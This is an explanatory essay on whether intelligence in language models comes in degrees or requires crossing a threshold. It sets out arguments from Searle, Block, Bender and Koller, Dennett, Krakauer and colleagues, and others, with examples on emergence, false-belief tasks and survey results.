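# Is intelligence in language models a matter of degree? The case against a threshold between statistics and intelligence

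## What the dispute is about

A large language model is a computer program that takes a passage of text and assigns a probability to every piece of text that might come next. To continue the passage, other software picks one of these pieces, adds it to the end and runs the model again. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are built on such models. In 2025, language models reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) treats such results as a step change in what AI can do with text-based problems, and adds that researchers still dispute what the results reveal about the models' cognition.

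Part of the dispute over whether language models are intelligent is whether the question has a yes-or-no answer. On the threshold view, a line separates systems that only process statistics from systems that are intelligent. On the graded view, intelligence in language models comes in degrees, with no point where statistics ends and intelligence begins.

### How developers build a language model

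A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which may be words or fragments of words. One common tokenizer splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness". During training, the model receives real text and, at each position, assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. After "The best pet is a", "dog" might get 0.4 and "cat" 0.3. The training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters (the billions of numbers inside it, also called weights) so that the token that actually came next would have received a slightly higher probability.

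The loss measures how bad the model's predictions were. The penalty for each token is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next, and the loss is the average penalty. A probability of 0.5 gives a penalty of 0.69, and 0.01 gives 4.6. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) formally states the loss as the expected negative log-likelihood, which makes language modelling a series of classification problems with the vocabulary as the set of possible answers. The formula has no term for grammar, facts or reasoning.

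Scaling means training larger networks on more text with more computation. The loss tends to fall along a predictable curve as these grow, and performance on most tasks improves smoothly too. *How important is language for human-like intelligence?* (2025) says that prediction training has surprising results if the model and corpus are "sufficiently large", the first being that models learn language at all. Part of the dispute is over how large is sufficient and whether things change at any particular size.

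Developers then train the model further, which they call post-training. They may fine-tune it on examples of instructions and good replies. Or they may have people rate its outputs, then make the preferred answers more likely through reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns reward. They train reasoning models to write out intermediate steps before answering. *Diversity or Precision?* (2025) describes ordinary prediction in the mathematical terms of reinforcement learning: the text so far is the state, the next token is an action, and each action earns a reward. So post-training changes what earns the reward, but the model still produces one token at a time.

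### What "only statistics" describes

The claim that a language model only does statistics is true of the original training objective, since the loss measures only how well the model's probabilities match the text. Many people also apply the claim to the trained network. On their view, which *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes fairly but rejects, a large model works like an n-gram model, a much older technique that counts how often sequences of n words occur and predicts from the counts. The large model would differ mainly in size and would not grasp the concepts or facts behind the words.

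This doesn't follow, because a loss function specifies how to score predictions but not how the network produces them. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, point out that predicting what comes after "2 + 2 =" is also an arithmetic task. A network could get the answer by memorizing that string or by adding. Both methods would have the same loss here, and their predictions would differ only on sums that weren't in the training text.

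Malach (2023), in *Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors are Universal Learners*, proved that even linear next-token predictors, which are among the simplest such models, can approximate any function that a Turing machine (the standard mathematical model of a computer) computes efficiently, provided the training data spell out the intermediate steps. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) proves that minimising next-token loss yields text that no test up to a given size can distinguish from the training text, even when the test examines many tokens at a time. Both results weaken the idea that predicting one token at a time must keep a model shallow. Neither shows what any particular commercial model has learned, and a defender of the threshold view can accept both, since models are trained precisely to produce text that passes for human text.

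Scott Alexander argues from natural selection in Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*. Evolution shaped human brains for survival and reproduction, yet a person doing a sum is thinking about neither. He also cites Anthropic's research on how its model Claude predicts where a line of text will break, which is next-token prediction because a line break is a token. The researchers found that the network represents quantities such as the current character count as positions on helix-shaped curves in a six-dimensional space, and compares them by rotating the curves rather than looking up word frequencies in a table.

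*LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (2024) adds that anyone who wants the most reductive description of a language model should call it a number cruncher rather than a next-token predictor. If "number cruncher" leaves out something real about the system, "next-token predictor" may too.

None of this shows that a given model does anything clever. Beckmann and Queloz themselves cite research in which models memorise training text word for word, pick up n-gram statistics and exploit shallow correlations. The training objective is compatible with all of these, so the argument has to move on to the model's behaviour and internal workings.

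### The two views at their strongest

In *Language Models are not Intelligence Models*, Roitblat gives the bluntest version of the threshold view, arguing that the only relation these models represent is the co-occurrence of tokens, and that no mechanism or evidence supports the idea that cognition could arise from it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarises another sceptical argument, that a system trained on linguistic form alone cannot learn what the forms mean, no matter how large it becomes.

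Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, defend a version that is harder to dismiss because it concedes that language models may have emergent capabilities, many of them likely to exceed human ones. They deny that capability amounts to intelligence. They would not call a calculator intelligent, even though it contains many efficient methods for arithmetic, because it can't draw analogies between those methods or modify one to serve a new purpose. For them, intelligence is doing "more with less" by finding a compact idea, such as the inverse square law, and carrying it from gravity to electrostatics to acoustics. On this account, a gifted mathematician is something other than a huge collection of calculators, and adding capabilities to a model may never make it any more like the mathematician.

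The graded view also has a strong form, and it is more than the observation that models keep improving. Keller and Eisenmann call it a misconception that a machine either has a cognitive capacity at human level or lacks it altogether; they cite evidence that such capacities lie on a continuum and vary among people. Beckmann and Queloz describe what the continuum might consist of inside a network. They distinguish three levels of understanding:

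- A model has conceptual understanding when one internal feature responds to the same thing under many descriptions, as a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures.
- It has state-of-the-world understanding when it links such features into facts, for example Michael Jordan to basketball player, and keeps track of changes.
- It has principled understanding when a compact procedure replaces a store of memorised cases.

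The same network contains all of these mechanisms alongside memorised passages and crude word-pattern detectors, so the useful question is which mechanism handles which task. A defender of the graded view can then say that models improve as better mechanisms take over more of the work and make fewer errors, and that this can produce sharp jumps on particular tasks without the whole system changing category.

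### Three things people call a threshold

A threshold of kind is a line between intelligent and non-intelligent systems. A threshold of scale is a model size or stage of training at which an ability appears. A threshold of task success is a sudden rise in the share of tasks a system completes.

Three-digit addition is the usual example of a threshold in model size. Krakauer and colleagues report that a model with 6 billion parameters got 1% of the sums right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%. Researchers call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it, larger ones have it, and extrapolation from the smaller ones would not have predicted it. Whether addition qualifies depends partly on how the answers are scored. Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* reports that three researchers at Stanford gave partial credit for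 each correct digit and found that the improvement became gradual.

Addition can also show that each threshold can exist without the other two. Suppose an engineer builds an adding machine as a table of memorised answers, and fills it at a steady rate until it covers all 810,000 pairs of three-digit numbers. She then replaces the table with a procedure that adds column by column and carries. Someone who thinks a worked-out method differs in kind from stored answers would say that the machine has just crossed a threshold. But its score had already risen to perfect without a jump as the table filled, and the replacement didn't change it.

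A small network trained only on addition can memorise its training examples for a long time, then switch within a short span to a general method. Researchers have observed this effect in small networks and named it grokking. Here an ability does appear at a definite stage. But by the standard of Krakauer and colleagues, the network is still a calculator, so it has not become a different kind of system. An examiner who tests it only on sums it has memorised will see a score of 100% both before and after the switch.

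Last, suppose a model improves gradually from 90% to 99% of sums correct, and its user needs fifty correct sums in a row to finish a job. If the mistakes are independent of one another, the share of flawless jobs rises from about 1 in 200 to about 3 in 5, even though the model has acquired no new ability and has not changed in any basic way.

ARC-AGI-1 is a set of abstract puzzles that tests how well a system adapts to novelty. Scores rose from 0% with GPT-3 in 2020 to 5% with GPT-4o in 2024, and that December OpenAI's o3 reached 75.7%. Chollet (2024), a co-founder of the organisation ARC Prize, called this a "step-function increase". It is a threshold of task success on one test. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* also comes close to claiming a difference in kind. It says that earlier language models had plenty of knowledge but could not recombine it into a new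 program for a new task, and that the o-series can. It also says that o3's workings were then a matter of speculation. The score can't support the claim about kind by itself, since o3 had trained on the public puzzles and used a good deal of computation on each answer. Still, a threshold theorist of this sort thinks some language models have already crossed the threshold.

### What "graded" commits one to

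The dispute is about less than people tend to assume. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, suggest that a system has general intelligence to the extent that it can use information to reach many different goals under many different conditions. That is a matter of degree, but it has many dimensions, and they see no non-arbitrary way to combine them into one scale or set a definitive threshold. One formula might give a system an intelligence of 3.56, and another, about as plausible, might give a very different number. A model can be far above people at one thing and below them at another, so the question of how intelligent it is overall may have no answer.

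A graded property can also rise fast, as children's height does during a growth spurt. It can have clear cases at both ends too, and we can tell that a basketball team is tall without a border between short and tall people. *What does it mean to understand language?* (2025) names GPT-2, an early model, as one of the clearest examples of a system that processes language only shallowly, because it had mastered the patterns of language but struggled to use language to do things in the world. The paper calls the precise boundary between those two abilities "somewhat elusive". We would expect that if the difference were one of degree, but a boundary can exist and still be hard to find.

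If intelligence is a matter of degree, the low end and the high end have to be degrees of the same thing, or at least of the same bundle of things. *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2021) records a talk in which Melanie Mitchell attacked this assumption. She listed the idea that a chess computer's intelligence is continuous with a human being's among the fallacies of AI research. Chilson and Schwitzgebel's view that intelligence has many dimensions answers part of the objection, since progress at chess need not be progress at anything else. A defender of the graded view still has to explain why gains in language models fall on the dimensions that matter.

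### What would count as evidence

The strongest support for the threshold view would be a property, specified in advance, that weaker systems lacked and stronger ones had, and whose appearance brought improvement on many unrelated tasks at once. Krakauer and colleagues would look for compressed internal representations that the network uses, with measurable gains in efficiency, generalisation and analogy-making; outward behaviour alone would not be enough for them. An internal representation of something other than co-occurrence would count against Roitblat's version of the view if it had a demonstrable effect on the output. Experiments bear much less directly on the claim that form can never yield meaning, because it is a claim of principle.

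Three findings would support the graded view: smaller models have weak or partial versions of an ability, scores rise smoothly when the marking gives partial credit, and failures become rarer as models improve. Jumps that remain under finer marking would count against the idea that abilities arrive gradually, and Alex Tamkin, a researcher at Anthropic, told Quanta Magazine that the literature contains some. Even then, it would take a further argument to show that a jump in an ability marks a difference in kind between statistics and intelligence.

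Single failures are poor evidence for either side. Models have miscounted the letter r in "strawberry", for example. Grzankowski and colleagues explain that a model may receive the word as "str", "aw" and "berry", without the individual letters, so the mistake looks more like a limit of perception than of reasoning. Keller and Eisenmann add that a failure proves that a capacity is absent only if one already assumes that capacities are all or nothing. Single successes are also poor evidence, since the answer may have been in the training data.

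Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, rely on accumulated behavioural evidence instead. They conclude that "by reasonable standards" some artificial systems are generally intelligent, as quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* According to Johnson's summary for the University of California, they sort the evidence into increasingly demanding tiers, from adequate conversation through expert problem-solving to revolutionary discovery, and judge that frontier models meet the first two. They therefore draw a yes-or-no conclusion from evidence that comes in degrees. Krakauer and colleagues could accept all of this evidence and still object that the tiers measure capability rather than intelligence.

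## Arguments about a line between statistics and intelligence

Most arguments for a line between statistics and intelligence describe a system that gives the right answers without understanding them. It helps to try them all on the same piece of text:

> Anna put the milk in the fridge and went to work. Ben moved it to the freezer, where it turned to ice. That evening Anna wanted some milk, so she opened the fridge.

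In a story where Ben moves the milk out of the fridge without Anna knowing, a reader who reaches "so she opened the" expects "fridge" next, because Anna thinks the milk is still there. Psychologists call stories like this false-belief tasks and use them to test whether children can keep track of what other people think. A language model can also complete the sentence with "fridge". The dispute is over whether a model could do this in every such story and still not be intelligent.

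### Arguments for a line

The best-known argument is John Searle's Chinese room, from *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980). Searle, who could not read Chinese, imagined himself in a room with a rulebook written in English. People outside pass in Chinese writing. He looks up the shapes in the rulebook and copies out the ones it prescribes in reply. The rules are so good that his replies read like a native speaker's. If someone passed in the story about Anna without its last word, he would complete it correctly without knowing that it was about milk.

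Searle later stated the argument as three premises and a conclusion. Programs operate on symbols by their form alone. Minds have contents, meaning that thoughts are about things. Form alone is not enough for content, and the man in the room is his evidence for this. So running a program is not enough for having a mind.

The usual reply is that Searle is only one part of the system, and the whole room might understand Chinese even if he doesn't, just as a brain understands English though no single neuron does. Searle answered that he could memorise the rulebook, leave the room and still understand nothing. That answer relies on our intuitions about a man who has memorised more rules than any library could hold, and it's not clear how reliable those intuitions are. Searle's argument also applies to every computer program, including a perfect simulation of a brain, so it doesn't distinguish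 weaker language models from stronger ones, and no discovery about what models can do would count against it. In *Has AI Succeeded?*, Rapaport (2026) allows that language models may not be intelligent, but thinks it matters more whether people take them to be.

Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) makes a narrower argument that is harder to reject. Block imagined a machine whose programmers had written out and stored every sensible conversation of a certain length. At each turn, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with everything said so far and prints the next line. It would finish Anna's story because a programmer once typed that ending. Block said it had "the intelligence of a toaster". If the machine's answers match an intelligent person's and the machine isn't intelligent, then intelligence must depend on how a system produces its answers as well as on what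 they are.

The graded view can accept that conclusion, but not the claim that a language model is such a table, which some arithmetic rules out. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, estimated in 1951 that each letter of English carries between 0.6 and 1.3 bits of information for someone who has seen the previous hundred letters, where a bit is the information in one fair coin toss. At the lower figure, there are about 2⁶⁰⁰ plausible passages of 1,000 letters, or roughly 10¹⁸⁰, compared with about 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. A model with a few hundred billion parameters can store only a tiny fraction of these passages, so it must have some way of composing text it has never seen. Lin (2026) makes the same point without the arithmetic in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, arguing that training approximates the probabilities of what comes next in any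 context rather than producing a table of canned completions. Block's argument doesn't settle whether a model's way of composing text is intelligent.

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argue that language models are limited by what they learn from. In their thought experiment, two English speakers live on separate islands and talk through an underwater telegraph cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands or anything on them, but it is good at spotting patterns and eventually learns to predict how one speaker will reply to the other. It then cuts the cable and takes that speaker's place. The octopus can manage small talk, but when the other islander reports a bear attack and asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, it cannot give a useful reply.

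Their premises are that meaning is a relation between words and what speakers intend to communicate, which lies outside language, and that the octopus gets only the words. They conclude that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn meaning. The octopus has read many messages about fridges, so it might well complete Anna's story, but it could not pick out a fridge.

The bear example supports this argument less than it seems to. The octopus fails because nobody on the cable had ever discussed bears or weapons, whereas a modern model's training text covers both at length. Its failure is therefore weak evidence about chatbots, and a sensible answer from a chatbot wouldn't refute Bender and Koller, because their conclusion depends on the definition of meaning. That conclusion also applies to fewer systems than people often suppose, since they defined a language model as a system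 trained only to predict strings of text. Many current models also train on images, and developers adjust nearly all of them using people's judgements of their answers. Someone could argue that human ratings are just more form, but they would have to make that case separately.

Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues gave this position its slogan in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021). A stochastic parrot strings together words from its training data according to how likely they are to occur together, without reference to what they mean. Lin points out that the phrase originally stood for a much broader critique, which also covered the size of models, the sources of their data and the harm that human-like synthetic text can do. People who now quote the slogan as if it proved that models understand nothing are using the conclusion of the octopus argument without its premises.

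Alan Turing had used the same image in 1950 when, as Rapaport recounts, he suggested that an oral examination can reveal whether someone understands a subject or has "learnt it parrot fashion". An examiner could ask what Anna will think when she finds no milk, or what she would have done if Ben had phoned her. Turing evidently thought that enough such questions would expose a parrot. Searle and Block hold that good answers alone, however many, are not enough, and much of the disagreement about language models stems from that difference.

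Krakauer and colleagues would not settle the matter by examination either. They would look for emergence, a word they reserve for cases where a system's parts organise themselves so that a much simpler description predicts what the system does. Their example is fluid dynamics, which predicts how water flows without tracking individual molecules. A sudden change is neither necessary nor sufficient for emergence. A computer program may do nothing useful until someone adds the final loop, for example, but its abrupt success then isn't emergence. By this definition, a language model has an emergent capability if it forms simplified internal variables and uses them to do a task.

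Krakauer and colleagues think intelligence also requires solving problems quickly, with little energy, and with ideas that the solver can easily adapt to new problems. A model would come closer to this if it completed Anna's story by applying one compact principle, that people act on what they last knew, and used the same principle for bluffs in poker and misunderstandings in novels. A model with separate rules of thumb for fridges and drawers would merely be capable. They also cite experiments in which monkeys and people learned associations between symbols. Through long practice, both developed the same organised pattern across neurons in the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory, but people could also acquire the pattern within minutes if someone explained the task. Krakauer and colleagues say that nobody has yet demonstrated an equivalent in a language model.

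This is a better test than the room or the octopus, because a model could pass it. But it doesn't obviously mark a line. Speed, economy and ease of adaptation all come in degrees, and their abstract describes intelligence as "increasingly efficient" use of capabilities. A principle can also carry over to poker but not to novels. So their account may give a scale, on which they place language models very low. They would need a further argument to show that the scale has a threshold.

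### The case for degrees

Daniel Dennett argued for much of his career that understanding comes from competence, whereas people usually assume the reverse. In *From Bacteria to Bach and Back* (2017), he points to termites, which build elaborate mounds although no termite has a plan of the mound, and to computers that do arithmetic without knowing what arithmetic is. He calls this competence without comprehension. In his view, comprehension consists of competences rather than something added to them, and a creature has more or less of it depending on how many competences it has and how well they work together.

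On this account, a system that can complete Anna's story has one small competence. A system that can also explain her surprise, predict what she would do if Ben had left a note, and work out where a thirsty burglar would look has several more. At some point we'd start to say that the system understands the story, and there would be no further fact about whether it really does.

Searle would say that this changes the subject, since the man in his Chinese room could have all those competences and still understand nothing. Dennett would answer that the man is the wrong place to look for understanding. Neither has an argument the other must accept, because they disagree about whether understanding is anything more than the ability to do everything that understanding lets one do.

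Keller and Eisenmann reject the idea that cognitive abilities are all or nothing. They review studies of theory of mind, the ability to track what others think, and the results look more like a matter of degree. In one study, researchers wrote new tests so that the model couldn't have seen the answers in training. Models scored above chance, larger ones did better than smaller ones, and GPT-4 scored about 10 percentage points below people. In another, an assistant who didn't know the hypothesis wrote forty new false-belief tasks, and GPT-4 solved about as many as six-year-old children do. These models are now old, but the argument depends more on the pattern of results than on how high the scores were.

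Even so, an intermediate score can come from a crude trick that works most of the time. A student who always picks the longest answer in a multiple-choice exam may beat chance without knowing the subject. To show that a model has part of an ability, one needs to know something about how it got its score.

*A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition* (Hussain, Mata and Wulff, 2025) addresses the burden of proof. Critics often call language models "just next-token predictors" without further argument. The paper calls this habit "Justaism" and objects that such critics neither specify the abilities that models supposedly lack nor show that models lack them.

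This complaint is fair, but it doesn't apply to every critic. Krakauer and colleagues, for example, say exactly which abilities they mean. The complaint also applies to enthusiasts. Anyone who says that a model "understands" Anna's story should say what the model can do that a parrot could not.

### The argument from prediction

The graded view has a more direct argument, which starts with Shannon. In *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948), he generated imitation English by copying more and more of its statistics. When he chose each letter according to the two before it, he got "IN NO IST LAT WHEY CRATICT FROURE". When he chose each word according to the word before it, he got "THE HEAD AND IN FRONTAL ATTACK ON AN ENGLISH WRITER". In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), he measured how much each kind of knowledge helps someone who has to predict the text:

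| What the predictor uses | Uncertainty per letter, in bits |
|---|---|
| Nothing (26 letters and the space, all equally likely) | 4.76 |
| How common each letter is | 4.03 |
| The previous letter | 3.32 |
| The previous two letters | 3.1 |
| How common each word is | 2.14 |
| Everything a person knows, given the previous 100 letters | 0.6 to 1.3 |

These figures measure the same thing as a language model's loss, but per letter and with logarithms to base 2. In Anna's story, spelling is enough to predict the "g" after "frid". Grammar makes "it" far more likely than "of" after "Ben moved". To predict "ice" after "turned to", it helps to know what freezers do. Predicting the final "fridge" depends on knowing what Anna believes. A person playing Shannon's guessing game uses all of this knowledge for the same task, guessing the next letter.

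Branwen (2020), in *The scaling hypothesis*, applied the idea to neural networks. Branwen, who writes as Gwern, argued that a network picks up the cheap regularities of text early, and that a larger one can reduce its loss further only by learning subtler ones. The occasion was GPT-3, a model that OpenAI had trained only to predict the next token of internet text. As *The scaling hypothesis* notes, GPT-3 could do some arithmetic, translate, unscramble anagrams and solve verbal analogies after seeing a few examples in its prompt. In steps, the argument is roughly this:

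1. A model reduces its loss only by giving more probability to the tokens that come next.
2. Once it has got all it can from spelling and grammar, further reductions depend on facts and on inferences about the situation that the text describes.
3. So a model whose loss falls far enough must capture facts and make inferences.
4. Every reduction is of the same kind, a bit more probability on the right token, so there is no step at which prediction ends and understanding begins.

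The second step makes learning sound more orderly than it is. In slides called *Intuitions on Language Models* (2024), Wei, then a researcher at OpenAI, goes through the sentence "Biden married Neilia Hunter, a student" word by word. Predicting the name takes knowledge of the world, predicting the comma takes knowledge of punctuation, and predicting "a" takes knowledge of grammar. He labels one prediction "impossible?". The different kinds of knowledge are mixed together, and a model can improve at all of them at once. This undercuts the idea that models learn in stages, from spelling up to inference, but it helps the case that intelligence is a matter of degree, because there is no stage at which facts first begin to matter.

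The third step is weaker than it looks. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026) argues that the training objective requires a model to keep all the information in its data that is useful for prediction, but that the model can also memorise and learn surface correlations. In Anna's story, a model might favour "fridge" only because the word so often appears with "milk", without tracking what Anna believes. To find out, one would have to swap the containers, so that Anna leaves the milk in the freezer and Ben moves it to the fridge. The right answer is then "freezer", although word association still favours "fridge".

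Training penalizes a model for relying on association in stories like the swapped one, which creates pressure to correct it. But the pressure is small. If a model raises its probability for the right container from 0.5 to 0.9, its penalty on that word drops from 0.69 to 0.11. Averaged over the story's 33 words, that is a reduction of about 0.018 per word, and most text doesn't involve characters with false beliefs.

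The LessWrong essay *larger language models may disappoint you* uses this to object that most of the abilities we care about may come with the last small reductions in loss, just above the uncertainty that no predictor could remove. The argument from prediction could then be correct in principle but useless in practice, because no affordable model would get that far. Interconnects' *How scaling changes model behavior* suggests, more hopefully, that very small reductions in loss could be disproportionately valuable. Both points can hold, because the loss counts every token equally, whereas people care much more about some tokens than others. When the loss falls, a model is capturing more of whatever the text depends on, but we need other tests to find out whether that includes beliefs like Anna's.

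Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) update Shannon's series in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*. They claim the first theory that predicts how fast loss falls when training data are the limiting factor. It needs only two measurements of the text: how quickly the correlation between two tokens fades as they get further apart, and how much the uncertainty about the next token shrinks with more context. Shannon made the second measurement with letters. The theory describes how fast prediction improves but leaves open what a network does internally to achieve the improvement. It therefore doesn't establish a threshold between statistics and intelligence, though defenders of that view might welcome a theory that contains only statistics.

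### Heaps and boiling water

The fourth step is supposed to rule out a line, and it has the form of an ancient puzzle that philosophers call the sorites, from the Greek for "heap". One grain of sand is not a heap, and adding one grain never turns something that isn't a heap into a heap. It seems to follow that there are no heaps.

Applying the same trick to Shannon's table shows that we can't infer from a smooth series that its two ends are alike. A predictor that knows only how common each letter is has an uncertainty of 4.03 bits and is plainly not intelligent. Reducing that uncertainty by a millionth of a bit surely can't make it intelligent. Fewer than three million such reductions bring it to the level of a person, so we would have to conclude that a person's predictions don't involve intelligence either. If we start with the person and go the other way, we would have to conclude that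 the table of letter frequencies is intelligent. These conclusions contradict each other, so the reasoning must be wrong.

Timothy Williamson argues in *Vagueness* (1994) that words like "heap" have sharp boundaries, but that we can't find them. On that view, there would be a line between statistics and intelligence, but nobody could use it. Dennett, by contrast, thinks we should stop looking for the first mammal. In *Intuition Pumps and Other Tools for Thinking* (2013), he considers the argument that every mammal had a mammal for a mother, so there must have been either infinitely many mammals or none. He replies that mammals are very different from the non-mammals they evolved from, even though no single birth marked the change.

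Rapaport notes that "cognition" is also vague, which is one reason he doesn't think "Can machines think?" has a yes-or-no answer. If "intelligence" works like "mammal", a letter-frequency table and a person can differ enormously, even in kind, with no point where one kind stops and the other starts.

Boiling water is a harder case because it does have a threshold. If you heat a pan of water steadily at sea level, its temperature rises at an even rate until it reaches 100°C, when the water starts turning to steam. Someone who had watched only the thermometer up to then might have predicted that the water would keep getting hotter. A smooth rise in one quantity doesn't rule out a sudden change in another.

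Such a change could easily go unnoticed in the loss. Suppose one token in ten thousand depends on someone's false belief, and the probability a model gives the right word in those cases suddenly rises from 0.1 to 0.9. The average loss would fall by about 0.0002, too little to see on a graph of the whole training run. If training a network to predict tokens doesn't show that its methods are shallow, as argued earlier, then steady improvement at prediction doesn't show that its methods change gradually.

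The example of boiling water shows that the fourth step is not a proof, but it doesn't show that language models undergo a similar transition. Krakauer and colleagues, who are themselves skeptical that models are intelligent, list several ways the comparison fails. Temperature is a single number, whereas the "scale" of a model stands for a huge collection of text and parameters that all affect one another. It isn't clear that abilities have distinct phases, or that a jump in accuracy reflects any reorganisation of the whole network. When water boils, we can identify a property that changes, such as density, and measure it before and after. A defender of the threshold view needs an equivalent property for intelligence. The rapid changes that researchers have found inside some networks during training are better candidates than anything in the loss curve.

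### What a failure shows

Arguments for a line often rest on a language model making a mistake that no intelligent person would make. Grzankowski and colleagues describe a related "robustness strategy", in which critics try to undercut the case for minds in language models by showing that the models' apparently intelligent behaviour breaks down too easily.

Tomer Ullman did this with false beliefs in 2023. In a standard task, someone finds a closed bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate" and so believes it contains chocolate. GPT-3.5 answered correctly. Ullman then made the bag transparent, so that the person could see the popcorn, and the model often still attributed the false belief. The equivalent for Anna would be a fridge with a glass door that let her see the milk was gone. Ullman concluded that models probably don't have a theory of mind.

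According to Keller and Eisenmann, later researchers examined these wrong answers and found that many of the errors disappeared when they stated explicitly that the person could see what was in the transparent bag. The model had more trouble with what a transparent bag lets people see, which it had only read about, than with beliefs. A sceptic can fairly reply that the researchers did part of the model's reasoning, but a system with no ability to track beliefs shouldn't benefit from the hint.

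Animal researchers have also wrongly blamed a failed test on low intelligence. In *Are We Smart Enough to Know How Smart Animals Are?* (2016), the primatologist Frans de Waal describes how scientists thought gibbons were less intelligent than other primates because they failed tests that involved pulling in food with tools lying on a flat surface. Then Benjamin Beck noticed that gibbons' hands, which are built for swinging from branches, are bad at picking things up from the ground. When he raised the strings used in the test to shoulder height, the gibbons solved the problem.

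Failures are still informative. In The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, Melanie Mitchell describes a study by Apple researchers who added irrelevant details to simple arithmetic problems. In one problem, Oliver picks some kiwis over three days, and five of them are smaller than average, which doesn't affect how many he has. Every model the researchers tested did substantially worse on such versions. When small, harmless changes cause errors across many problems, the model was most likely using a method tied to the usual wording. A critic can reasonably infer that the method is poor. Inferring that there is no reasoning at all requires the all-or-nothing premise again. Keller and Eisenmann accuse a 2025 study of logic puzzles of making that inference.

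### Whether there is one scale

De Waal also objects to ranking animals on a ladder from dull to clever, and this objection applies to the graded view as much as to the threshold view. Species have different abilities because they have different problems to solve. Clark's nutcracker, a North American bird, hides more than twenty thousand pine nuts across many square miles and later recovers most of them. Most people could not do that, but it would be silly to conclude that the bird is more or less intelligent than they are.

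Mitchell's "jagged intelligence" is the same idea applied to AI. In people, being good at one thing often predicts being good at similar things, which is why we trust someone who can do advanced mathematics to do simple sums. The Yale Review quotes Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, as saying that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". But it also reports that he believes predicting text well requires a model of the world, including people's hopes and motivations. Mitchell concludes that if language models do have such world models, those world models aren't like ours.

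Chilson and Schwitzgebel call human-like thinking "familiar intelligence" and the AI kind "strange intelligence". They predict that AI abilities will be jagged, with strengths and blind spots that we find bizarre, because the systems are built so differently from us. An image classifier, for example, may mistake a strawberry for a toy poodle. But people fall for optical illusions, which would look just as ridiculous to anything that didn't fall for them, and nobody takes the illusions as evidence that people lack general intelligence. The same argument also means that a high IQ score, which may go along with wide abilities in people, doesn't guarantee them in a machine.

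If they are right, "GPT-4 is more intelligent than GPT-3" does not compare amounts of a single quantity, as "this bath is hotter than that one" does. It can still be true in a limited way, because when one model does at least as well as another on everything we test, and better on some of it, we can rank the two without deciding how much each ability counts. When each model is better at something, there may be no fact about which is more intelligent. The graded view can still be held, but only as a claim about many separate abilities, each of which comes in degrees.

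Jaggedness is a bigger problem for the threshold view. A threshold on a single scale is just one point, but with many scales somebody has to decide which abilities count and how much of each is enough, and any choice will look arbitrary. A defender can avoid this problem by arguing that a single property, such as Krakauer and colleagues' reuse of compact ideas, matters more than all the others. Jaggedness then supports the defender, since a system that carried its ideas from one problem to the next shouldn't get a problem wrong because it mentions that a few kiwis are small.

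### What researchers think

In *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models*, Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues (2025) asked researchers whether current systems based on language models are intelligent, and whether future systems based on similar technology will be. Between November 2024 and January 2025, 303 people completed the survey, mostly academics in Europe and North America who work on language processing, machine learning, neuroscience and related subjects.

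| | Strongly agree | Agree | Disagree | Strongly disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current systems | 3% | 27% | 40% | 31% |
| Future systems | 7% | 33% | 44% | 16% |

Respondents largely agreed on what intelligence involves. About 86% chose generalisation, 83% adaptability and 83% reasoning. For each of these, between 54% and 59% said that current systems lacked it. Opinions seem to vary with age or seniority. About 56% of students called current systems intelligent, while about 77% of senior researchers said they weren't. When respondents could tick any entities they considered intelligent, language models ranked between ants and amoebas.

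The survey is more useful as a record of opinion than as evidence about models. Respondents chose to take part and were judging systems from early 2025 or earlier. The question also assumes much of what is in dispute, because it treats intelligence as something a system has or lacks. Højer and colleagues chose it knowing of Dennett's argument for a spectrum and de Waal's against a hierarchy. An answer of "strongly agree" shows how sure a respondent is, not how intelligent the system is. Several respondents used the comment boxes to say that intelligence is a spectrum, and 62% of the sample thought that no existing test measures it adequately.

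A year later, Chen and colleagues argued in a comment in *Nature* that AI already has human-level intelligence. Brian Leiter, a philosopher of law, asked readers of his blog, Leiter Reports, for their views in a post titled *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?*, which received 51 replies. One philosopher said the claim had been true for more than two years. Another reader said "No, of course not", and Leiter then asked for arguments.

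Several replies repeat the older arguments. Chen and colleagues informally define general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do. One commenter objects that a large enough lookup table would meet this definition. He adds that we are right to judge people and machines by different standards. A glance is enough to identify fruit in a grocery shop, unless we know that skilled manufacturers have been filling the shelves with imitations. Similarly, he argues, we know that engineers built language models to produce human-like text, so such text is weaker evidence of intelligence when it comes from a model.

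That seems right, and it limits what behaviour can show. Behaviour is still evidence, though weaker, and the fruit shopper can learn more by cutting a piece of fruit open.

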